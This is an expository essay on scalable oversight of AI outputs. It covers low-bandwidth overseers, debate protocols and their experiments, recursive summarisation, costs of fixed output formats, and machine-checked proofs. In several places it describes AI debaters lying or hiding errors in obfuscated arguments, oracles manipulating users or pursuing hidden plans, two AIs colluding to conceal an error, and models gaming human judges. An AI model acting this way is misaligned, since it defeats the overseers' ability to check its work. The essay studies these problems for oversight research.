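A translator uses knowledge that they can access only when they see the whole sentence. Someone who sees one word at a time can't use it, and may not be able to explain it to anyone else. Christiano accepts that his proposal would make translations worse. After the task has been split enough times, the helpers might know no French and have to rely on a dictionary.

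Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that the same loss would affect corrigibility as well as translation. Corrigibility roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control. To do this, a person has to work out what a request means and what the user would object to, which also depends on knowledge they cannot fully explain. Dai expects that overseers who see only small pieces would take requests too literally without noticing the ambiguity.

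A reviewer would have the same problem. "He is well known at the police station" could mean that a man has a long criminal record or that he delivers the officers' lunch. Someone who reads the whole assessment knows which is meant, but a reviewer who sees only that sentence may not realise it has two meanings.

Christiano answers that the group could consult outside sources, including human experts, to learn what the overseers don't know. Dai replies that this moves the problem to the experts. If they see large pieces of text, an attack could reach them, and if they see only small pieces, they can't use their knowledge either.

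In the discussion that followed, Dai asked whether the overseers were just "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm that programmers could run on a computer. Christiano saw two advantages in his approach. Even with small inputs, people can express more than programmers can write by hand. More importantly, if an algorithm worked but was hopelessly slow, developers could train a model to approximate its results quickly. He called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" and agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped it would improve as the group grew.

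Christiano also distinguishes mistakes from disloyalty. He thinks an AI that misunderstands its user can still be trying to help, and his proposal is mainly meant to ensure that it is trying. This does little to help a reviewer, because an honest overseer can still miss a wrong dose.

Neither of them had experiments to settle the disagreement. The 2020 experiments, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, support Dai. The combined verdict was unreliable even though those judges saw much more than 27 bits. But a debate about a picture that ends with a judge looking at a single pixel suggests that at least some judgements can be split into pieces that small.

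Evan Hubinger, whose own ideas on the subject appear in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), raised a more practical doubt. In an online exchange with Dai, he wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning that other AI systems would probably be more capable for the same cost. He preferred to filter out strange inputs before they reached the overseer. Christiano's point about approximating slow algorithms partly answers this doubt, because a trained model wouldn't have to go through thousands of tiny steps each time. But if those steps produce a poor translation, the model's faster approximation of it will also be poor.

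### Less influence, but less to check

The fewer answers an AI can choose from, the less it can influence its readers, but a very short answer also leaves them little to check. Suppose an engineer asks an AI that can only answer "yes" or "no" whether a 300-page design is safe, and it answers "yes". That answer carries at most 1 bit of information and comes with no evidence.

A yes-or-no answer may still be informative if the engineer knows the oracle's record. Suppose that 80% of designs are safe, so the engineer starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given design is safe. An oracle that is right 95% of the time, for safe and unsafe designs alike, removes 0.49 bits on average, while one that always answers "yes" removes none. But the engineer can't tell from a single "yes" which kind of oracle gave it, and reading the design to check takes ten and a half hours.

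The police officer's risk score was just as short, but it came from a tool with such a record. Without one, the engineer has to accept the oracle's answer on trust.

An explanation would help, but it needs more bits. "The bolts at joint 14 can hold 20 kilonewtons, and the load on them is 26" gives the engineer something specific to check. At 6 bits a word, those 16 words come to about 100 bits, the size at which Christiano no longer feels safe.

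A short answer can also direct the engineer to evidence that is already in the design. Suppose the oracle must name the page with the most serious fault, or say that there is none. It then has 301 possible answers, or 8.2 bits. The engineer can read the named page in about two minutes and, if the fault is visible there, confirm it. But if the oracle answers "none", the engineer is no better off than with "yes", because no single page shows that the other 299 are sound.

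An answer can be long and checkable and still leave the AI almost no choice. The smaller prime factor of the 600-digit number in the first section has about 300 digits, or 1,000 bits, far above any limit discussed here. But if a computer tests each answer and shows it to people only if it is one of the two prime factors, the AI can get only one of two numbers through, or nothing, a choice of at most 1.6 bits. So the length of an answer doesn't matter if a machine can reject nearly everything else the AI might have written. Most open-ended questions have no such test, although formal proofs come close.

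Limiting an AI to a few possible answers also doesn't limit the consequences of acting on them. A wrong "yes" might lead people to build a bridge that collapses, even if the oracle didn't intend to manipulate anyone. Sarma and Hay warn that a superintelligent oracle could also use hard-to-verify answers to carry out plans its users don't know about.

### Waiting for the outcome

Low-bandwidth oracles are most useful when users can later check each answer against the outcome. They then don't need an explanation with each answer, because they can keep a record of how often the oracle is correct. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example about shares, a result comes in every week.

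When a question has no clear outcome, the users may be able to arrange a comparison. For example, if they ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The users' judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

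Comparing the oracle's choice with a random project requires an extra project each time, and each comparison provides little information. Suppose a good oracle's choice beats the random project 80% of the time and a useless oracle's choice does so 50% of the time. Each win then multiplies the odds that the oracle is good by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Starting from even odds, it takes five wins in a row to reach about 10:1. If people judge the projects, the oracle might also learn to pick those that look successful, as the models in Wen's experiments learned to write convincing arguments.

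Observing the outcome reveals much less about the bridge design. Suppose a faulty bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each year and a sound one never collapses. A faulty bridge then has a 95% chance of standing for five years, so five years without a collapse raise the odds that the design was sound from 4:1 to only 4.2:1.

If the oracle answers "no" and the engineers believe it, nobody builds the bridge or finds out whether it would have stood. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about asking their counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody would test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. For the bridge, engineers would sometimes have to build a design without knowing whether the oracle had answered that it was unsafe.

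## Can a long text be checked by reading only a small part of it?

An average reader needs 84 minutes to read a text of 1,000 sentences with 20 words each. If one sentence is wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 sentences at random has a 2% chance of coming across it, and would have to read 900 for a 90% chance.

Suppose a critic knows where the error is. The critic says which half of the text contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. Ten such choices narrow a text of 1,024 (2¹⁰) sentences to a single sentence, which the reviewer can read in five seconds.

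Random sampling is better for measuring how common errors are. If 100 of the 1,000 sentences were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong sentence 88% of the time. A reviewer can therefore reject a careless text after reading a short sample, but can't rule out a single wrong dose. A guided search can find the wrong dose, but only if the critic is competent and honest. If the critic points to nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the text is sound or the critic missed the error.

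### Proofs that a few random bits can test

Random sampling can catch even a single error if the writer encodes the text suitably. Computer scientists proved this in the 1990s with the probabilistically checkable proofs (PCP) theorem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that if a computer can check a solution in a reasonable time, somebody can rewrite the solution so that a checker learns something useful about its correctness by reading only three randomly chosen bits of it.

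One check of three bits isn't enough to be confident, but the checker can repeat it. Suppose each check catches a faulty proof half the time. Seven independent checks read 21 bits and miss a faulty proof once in 128 times, however long the proof is.

A simple code shows how one error can spread. It encodes a 10-bit message as a list of 1,024 entries, one for each possible selection of the bits, and each entry records whether its selection contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing one bit of the message changes the entry for every selection that includes it, which is half of the list. Someone who compared 20 random entries in the old and new lists would miss the difference about once in a million times. A proof checker has no correct list to compare with, so the codes behind the theorem are more complicated. Their checks must also show whether the list encodes anything at all and, if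 so, whether it encodes a valid proof.

The theorem requires an exact rule for what counts as a correct proof, because the code is built around that rule. The writer must also produce the coded version, which is longer than the original, and commit to it before the checker chooses which bits to read.

Ordinary prose doesn't meet these conditions. A wrong date in the police assessment changes only one sentence, and nobody has an exact rule for what makes a summary of an interview fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false when correctness depends on a "black box", something the checker can consult but not look inside, such as human judgement. They argue that reading very little can still be enough for a judge if two AIs compete.

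### Two AIs and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such a competition in *AI safety via debate*. A person asks a question, and two AIs each state an answer. The AIs take turns making short statements, and then the person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One AI's gain is the other's loss. Neither AI is told to lie, and both may give the same answer. Developers would train the AIs through many debates, and could then use their answers without holding a debate.

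The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would choose Alaska, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add.

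A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a conclusion rests on five claims, each of those rests on five more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has 15,625 claims, and a debate reaches only one. That claim is informative because the loser would have steered the debate towards one that was better for their side if it existed.

For this to work, a debater has to lose after a single refuted point, even if their other points were good. People don't normally judge arguments this way. Irving and colleagues expect that a judge may be tempted to keep believing a debater's more convincing point, and may need explicit instructions not to.

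The debaters also need evidence to cite that neither of them can fake. For the police assessment, this would be the case file. If Alice defends the assessment, Bob might cite the page of the file that mentions the witness the assessment left out.

### Counting primes in six steps

Repeated halving also works on arguments too long for anybody to write down. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. She has to split her total into two halves, and Bob disputes one of them:

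| Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 primes in 1–64 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 8 in 33–64 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 4 in 49–64 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 2 in 49–56 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 1 in 49–52 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 |
| 1 in 51–52 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 |

The judge works out that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. Apart from that, the judge only had to check six additions. If Alice had started with 18, she could have split it correctly every time, and Bob would have had no false claim to dispute. Checking a count of the primes up to a billion this way would take only 30 splits.

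Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, describes how far this method can go. A judge alone can answer only questions that take a reasonable amount of calculation (the class P). A judge who receives a proposed solution can also solve problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring (NP). With a debate of reasonable length, the judge can decide every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer needed an astronomically long time (PSPACE).

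This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a calculation, and Bob gives the number of a step that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, the result of that step and its two inputs. If the calculation has m steps, that comes to

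log₂ m + 3 bits

or 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The paper concludes that about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. But by its own theorems, 20 is roughly the minimum for a problem in which every bit of the input matters, and longer calculations can need more.

These bits are all from a calculation. A 20-word English sentence has about 120 bits, and the judge may need background knowledge to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether judging debates between real language models takes as little reading as the theory predicts.

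### A picture the judge cannot see

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel of it.

An honest debater might say that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar answers that the picture shows a dog on grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge can check. A debater who could disprove a claim by revealing a pixel but doesn't has in effect conceded it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they did not report how many games they played.

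They did measure results in an experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a small neural network. They had trained it to recognise digits from four or six random pixels. In the debates, one program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. In one version, the liar had to name its digit at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge ended up with the right digit:

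| | Random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Fixing the lie helped so much because the honest program could then select pixels to rule out one particular digit. The pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8 may not be the ones that distinguish it from a 5. When the lie wasn't fixed, the dishonest program could also try all nine wrong digits on each image and use whichever worked.

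Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so if the liar called a 5 an 8, the honest program couldn't show that the stroke needed to complete the 8 was missing. Debaters who could quote the police assessment but not the case file would have the same difficulty with the missing witness.

The experiment doesn't show whether AIs trained by debate would become honest, because Irving and colleagues decided in advance which program would lie. It also doesn't test their worry that people may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite, since the judge was a machine with no opinions about the digits.

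### Errors that neither side can find

Bob can win only if he can find the error. Suppose Alice claims that N, the 600-digit product of two large primes from the first section, is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains an actual factor. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong about at least one range. But finding out which one would mean factoring N, so Bob has to guess. If he guesses correctly, Alice splits that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again.

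This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example. The problem also arose in practice in 2020, when people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments that their opponents knew were wrong without being able to say where.

The judge can hardly tell such an argument from a sound one. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If Bob challenges a step at random, the judge will find that the step is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a sound argument. Bob can insist that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say that about a sound argument too. The judge therefore has to rely on random sampling, and would need about 690 debates to have an even chance of finding the error.

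### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already proposed one way around the problem, called doubly-efficient debate, in a 2023 paper. Alice must write her whole argument in steps that a person could check, and Bob then checks every step. An honest debater, whether Alice or Bob, needs little more computing power than it takes to produce the argument, even if the opponent has an unlimited amount. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the argument's length.

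One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice goes through the studies and excludes one, claiming that 75% of people would agree its method has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the method has that flaw, without looking at the other studies. Alice wins if close to 75% of the raters see the flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

The conclusion also must not depend too heavily on small differences in human judgement. Let K be the most that the probability of the final answer can change for each unit of change in the raters' probabilities. The number of judgements required grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 would require about 20 million answers about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, so a practical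 version would need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

The other conditions are harder to relax. The debaters have to predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements have to be right. The theorem also covers only arguments that people could check in full given enough time. For a large change to a program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Debate was attractive partly because it seemed to make such documentation unnecessary.

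### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, does not require writing out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until the last round, when a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she was right about the direction.

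Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is wrong by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from hiding the error, and Bob doesn't need to find it.

An honest Alice knows which of her claims are true. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, she can pick that claim. Bob then has to either change his mind in a later round, which exposes an inconsistency, or contradict the person at the end. Alice earns a reward either way, and the rewards grow each round so that the last ones outweigh any earlier losses.

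The method works only for arguments that don't depend too precisely on any of their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, so if each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong could be as high as 100%.

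In the police assessment, a high risk score that rests on a dozen separate signs would be fairly stable, and more so than an alibi that requires a train ticket, a timestamp and a witness all to be genuine. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a correct answer, the protocol rejects the answer because it can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

Stability also affects the cost of training. With ten claims in each of five rounds, simple recursive debate would need about 10⁵, or 100,000, debates to catch one hidden error. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, before it provides a useful training signal. But the computing power that Bob may need grows about eightfold with each claim that Alice adds to a round, so her lists have to be short. Alice must also know the answer to every claim that could come up. (An early version of the paper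 had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and corrected.)

The guarantee applies to training, where Alice earns the most on average by answering correctly. A single debate doesn't prove that a particular answer is right. An officer who judged one small claim at the end of a debate about the police assessment would still not know whether to rely on the assessment.

### Debates with human judges

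The theory assumes competent judges, and only experiments can show whether people are good enough. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. They tested both methods with human experts and with AI ones:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
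| Human experts | 84% | 74% |
| AI experts | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, debate was significantly better (p = 0.04). If both answers are equally likely and judges err equally often in both directions, a verdict provides about 0.37 bits at 84% accuracy and 0.17 bits at 74%. Debate therefore roughly doubled the information in a verdict, but not necessarily the review bandwidth, which also depends on how long the debates took.

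With AI experts, there was no significant difference. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. The AIs of 2023 were much worse at arguing for wrong answers, so a second AI had fewer lies to expose. Today's models are more persuasive, so this result may not apply to them. Judges also varied widely. The better half were right in at least 90% of the human debates, close to the estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

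*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Khan and colleagues (2024) also found debate better than consultancy. But in both experiments, the consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time. In practice, people consult a model that is usually right, and an oversight method has to improve on the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge with 84% accuracy would do better to accept all its answers.

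*Confirmation bias* used this harder comparison in two studies of simple methods for helping human judges. None of the methods made the judges more accurate overall than consulting the model openly. The paper also reports no known published experiment in which human judges did better with any oversight method than by openly consulting a modern frontier model. The studies tested only simple methods and questions with two possible answers, so more elaborate debates might still help.

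Judges' existing beliefs matter too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many of them had strong opinions, and were right 70.1% of the time with debate. Language models given similar profiles and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, so a model that imitates a biased person may be a better judge than the person.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) asked judges for their answers before and after a debate, which separates the effect of the debate from what they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which would fit 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. That is a real improvement, but if the questions had two equally likely answers, the final accuracy would give only about 0.02 bits of information per question. Judges who were highly confident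 after the debate were right more often, so a developer could give their verdicts more weight.

The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But it gives a p-value of 1.0 for this increase, so the test found no evidence of an effect.

Researchers have more data on language models as judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the results of debate and three other oversight games change as models become more capable. In debate, the overseeing model did better as its general ability increased, while greater ability did not help the model trying to deceive it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded most often of the four games at the same gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.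 Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, whereas two cooperating AIs could agree not to mention an error.

### Summaries of summaries

In recursive summarisation, a model summarises each section of a long text, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary is left. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise whole books this way, with people judging the summaries of individual parts.

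Suppose a book has 100,000 words, and each summary reduces 1,000 words to 100. The model writes 100 summaries of the book, then ten summaries of those, then one summary of the ten. A person can check any one summary by reading 1,100 words, which takes under five minutes, whereas reading the whole book takes seven hours.

Checking all 111 summaries would take eight and a half hours, longer than reading the book. But someone who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it down through the three levels in 14 minutes. This is also a guided search, but the reader, rather than a critic, picks what to check.

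Some information is lost at every level. If a relevant detail has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 51% chance of surviving three. By the data-processing inequality, a later summary can't restore what an earlier one dropped unless the model goes back to the book.

At the first level, the summaries leave out details that seem unimportant in their own section. A crime novel might mention in chapter 2 that the gardener is left-handed, and reveal only in chapter 30 that the murderer is left-handed. A good summary of chapter 2 could leave out the detail about the gardener.

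The second level can lose connections between sections. If two chapters give different dates for the same event, a reader can see the contradiction only if both summaries kept the date. By the third level, there is little room for qualifications, so "the gardener may have lied" can become "the gardener lied".

Each of the 111 summaries could be a fair account of the text it was based on, and a person who checked them one by one could approve them all. The final summary might still not explain how the detective solved the case. Tracing its sentences back to their sources wouldn't reveal the omission, because none of them mentions the gardener's hand.

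## What is gained and lost when open-ended work must fit a fixed format?

Suppose the police force replaces the 20-page assessment with a form of five fields, each with four options. The form has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible versions, so it holds at most

5 × log₂ 4 = 10 bits

An officer can read the form in seconds and check each field against the case file. But suppose the model overlooked a witness and the form has no field for witnesses. If the form would have looked the same had the model noticed the witness, the officer can't find the mistake by reading the form, however carefully.

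Restricting an AI to a short list of permitted answers limits how much it can influence its readers. The fields of a form also determine which faults a reviewer can find.

### How many faults do the fields cover?

Suppose a fifth of assessments are faulty. With the form, an officer catches 90% of the faults that concern one of the fields and none of the others, and wrongly rejects 2% of sound assessments. The first row of the table shows the reviewer from the first section, who reads prose:

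| | Faults caught | False alarms | Bits per verdict | Accepted assessments that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 60% | 10% | 0.15 | 10% |
| Form covering half of the faults | 45% | 2% | 0.18 | 12% |
| Form covering 80% of the faults | 72% | 2% | 0.35 | 7% |

When the form's fields cover half of the faults, verdicts are slightly more informative than with prose because there are fewer false alarms, but more faulty assessments get through. The form catches more faults than prose only if its fields cover more than two thirds of them.

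Adding fields lets a reviewer check for more kinds of fault. A field for "witnesses in the case file" would let the officer compare the model's list with the file, whereas a missing name is easy to overlook in continuous prose. But designers can only add fields for faults they have thought of. An "anything else" field can cover the rest, though the officer would have to read its contents as prose.

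### Does a fixed format make the answers worse?

A format can also change how often the AI is right. Many developers ask for answers in JSON, a format that puts each part of an answer into a named field so that other programs can read it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared JSON and similar formats with plain text. On reasoning tasks, models usually did worse the more strictly the researchers imposed the format. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems in plain text, but 49% when the prompt specified which JSON fields to fill in.

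One cause was the order of the fields. In another task, models had to join the last letters of several names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In the strictest setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in its answer before its reasons, so it couldn't use the reasoning to work out the answer.

Some of the losses probably came from broken JSON rather than bad reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the fields, but a program couldn't read 60% of its JSON answers to those problems. On some tasks the format helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash became considerably better at choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because the format ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

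Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells software for enforcing formats, argues in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One prompt for the strict setting told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON, while the plain-text prompt specified the answer format. The plain-text setting also benefited from a second language model, which picked out the final answer from each response. On one set of recorded answers, scoring with the second model gave 57%, while a program that accepted only the requested wording gave 35%.

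Kurt then reran three of the tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts. The enforced format scored slightly higher each time (78% to 77%, 77% to 73% and 44% to 41%). The four-point lead came on the last-letter task, which has 150 questions, so it amounts to six questions and could easily be chance. The rerun, which covered only one model, is better evidence that the large losses were avoidable than that formats help. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepts that the original study had major flaws but doesn't conclude that formats are harmless.

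### Blocking the tokens that break the format

The strict setting uses constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 100%, and picks one of those tokens.

Suppose a field must contain a whole number, and the model gives "460" a probability of 50%, "450" 25% and "about" 25%. Removing "about" leaves 75%, so the probability of "460" rises to 0.5/0.75, or 67%, and that of "450" to 33%. If 460 is correct, the restriction makes the model more accurate without adding any information about the question. However, the restriction also prevents the model from giving a correct answer that isn't a whole number, such as 460.50.

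Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, turn this into a theorem. If Y\* is the correct answer, its probability under the constraint is

P_C(Y\*) = P(Y\*) / Z\*

Z\* is the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to Y\*, multiplied across all the steps. It is never more than 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the format allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same.

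Their experiments with eleven models agree with the theorem. When the prompt and the expected format were the same, constrained answers were at least as accurate as unconstrained ones. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, such as anything other than four letters in the last-letter task. Part of the improvement is only better formatting, because the study marked a correct answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it.

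The theorem takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside a JSON field. In the same experiments, models that reasoned this way often scored lower than models that reasoned freely. Forcing models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

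Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic, in four formats. All six open-weight models (which anyone can download) were less accurate on average when they had to use a format. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6.

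A likely reason is that models wrote out less of their working. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the length changed a lot.

Enforcing the format raised the share of answers that fitted it from 56% to 92%, but accuracy slipped from 57% to 56%, compared with 62% for free text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome in small models "wrong answer, valid schema". Reviewers therefore can't assume that the contents of a neatly completed form are right.

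The remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. It can write a free answer and then convert it in a second step, or it can think in a scratchpad before it fills in the form. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a single pass in which the format constraint applies only after the model produces a particular token. Lee and colleagues found that the two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in two. That method also roughly doubles the amount of text the model generates. The scratchpad improved accuracy about as often but lowered it in 11 comparisons.

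Newer commercial models may not need the remedy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's score in mathematics fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced XML, a format that marks each part of a text with tags. The output followed the format, but the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

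Most of these tests have one right answer, unlike a police assessment. Lee and colleagues also had models write longer texts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a language model judged their quality. Qwen3-8B scored 51.5% in free text, 13.7 points less when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and 6.1 points less when it wrote first and converted afterwards. The scratchpad didn't help with these texts. Removing the markup barely changed the scores overall, so the judge wasn't just reacting to it.

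With the two-step method, the officer sees the form but not the draft, and the conversion can drop a doubt or introduce a mistake. Tam and colleagues noticed occasional errors of this kind in Llama 3 8B's conversions. Keeping the draft on file would at least let the officer check a field that seems odd against it.

### Right in a short answer, wrong in a long one

A reviewer cannot reliably check a long report by asking the AI about its facts one at a time, as Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) show in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They wrote five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Sixteen models answered each question on its own and also answered all five together in one longer text.

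Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than when they covered them in one long answer. For 73% to 78% of facts, a model was right in both formats or wrong in both, and being wrong in both was more common. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right in short answers and 38% in long ones, and the two agree 75% of the time, which is typical of the study. Then out of 100 facts:

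| | Long answer right | Long answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer right | 29 | 16 |
| Short answer wrong | 9 | 46 |

When the short answer is right, the long text gets the same fact right only 64% of the time (29 of 45). Checking the short answer perfectly provides 0.18 of the 0.96 bits needed to know whether the long text is right about that fact.

The decline from the first fact to the fifth may be partly because the later questions were harder. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that a run of correct answers made the next one more likely to be correct, which they call momentum. But half of the topics were among Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half among its least viewed, so a run of correct answers may just mean that the model is more accurate on that topic. The models had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

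A form may be more accurate than a report if the model fills in each field as a separate question. But a correct form doesn't show that the same model's report on the same case is correct, so if people are going to rely on the report, somebody has to check the facts in it.

### Proofs that a machine checks

Some formats let a reviewer skip most of the text. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A reviewer who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof, but still has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the author added. Authors can leave gaps in a proof, marked with the word "sorry", but Lean can list the gaps and added assumptions that a result depends on.

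A fixed format can save a lot of reading. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI hasn't published it because a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct. At 500 words a page and 238 words per minute, reading it once would take about 40 hours, and following the argument would take far longer.

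OpenAI's practice has varied. In February, it published attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August, it published ten more results and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each of these results came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

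### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Most of the manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the count as 300 formalised results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. (The total apparently leaves out three that OpenAI had already withdrawn.)

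OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers and said that some of the unformalised results might be wrong, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

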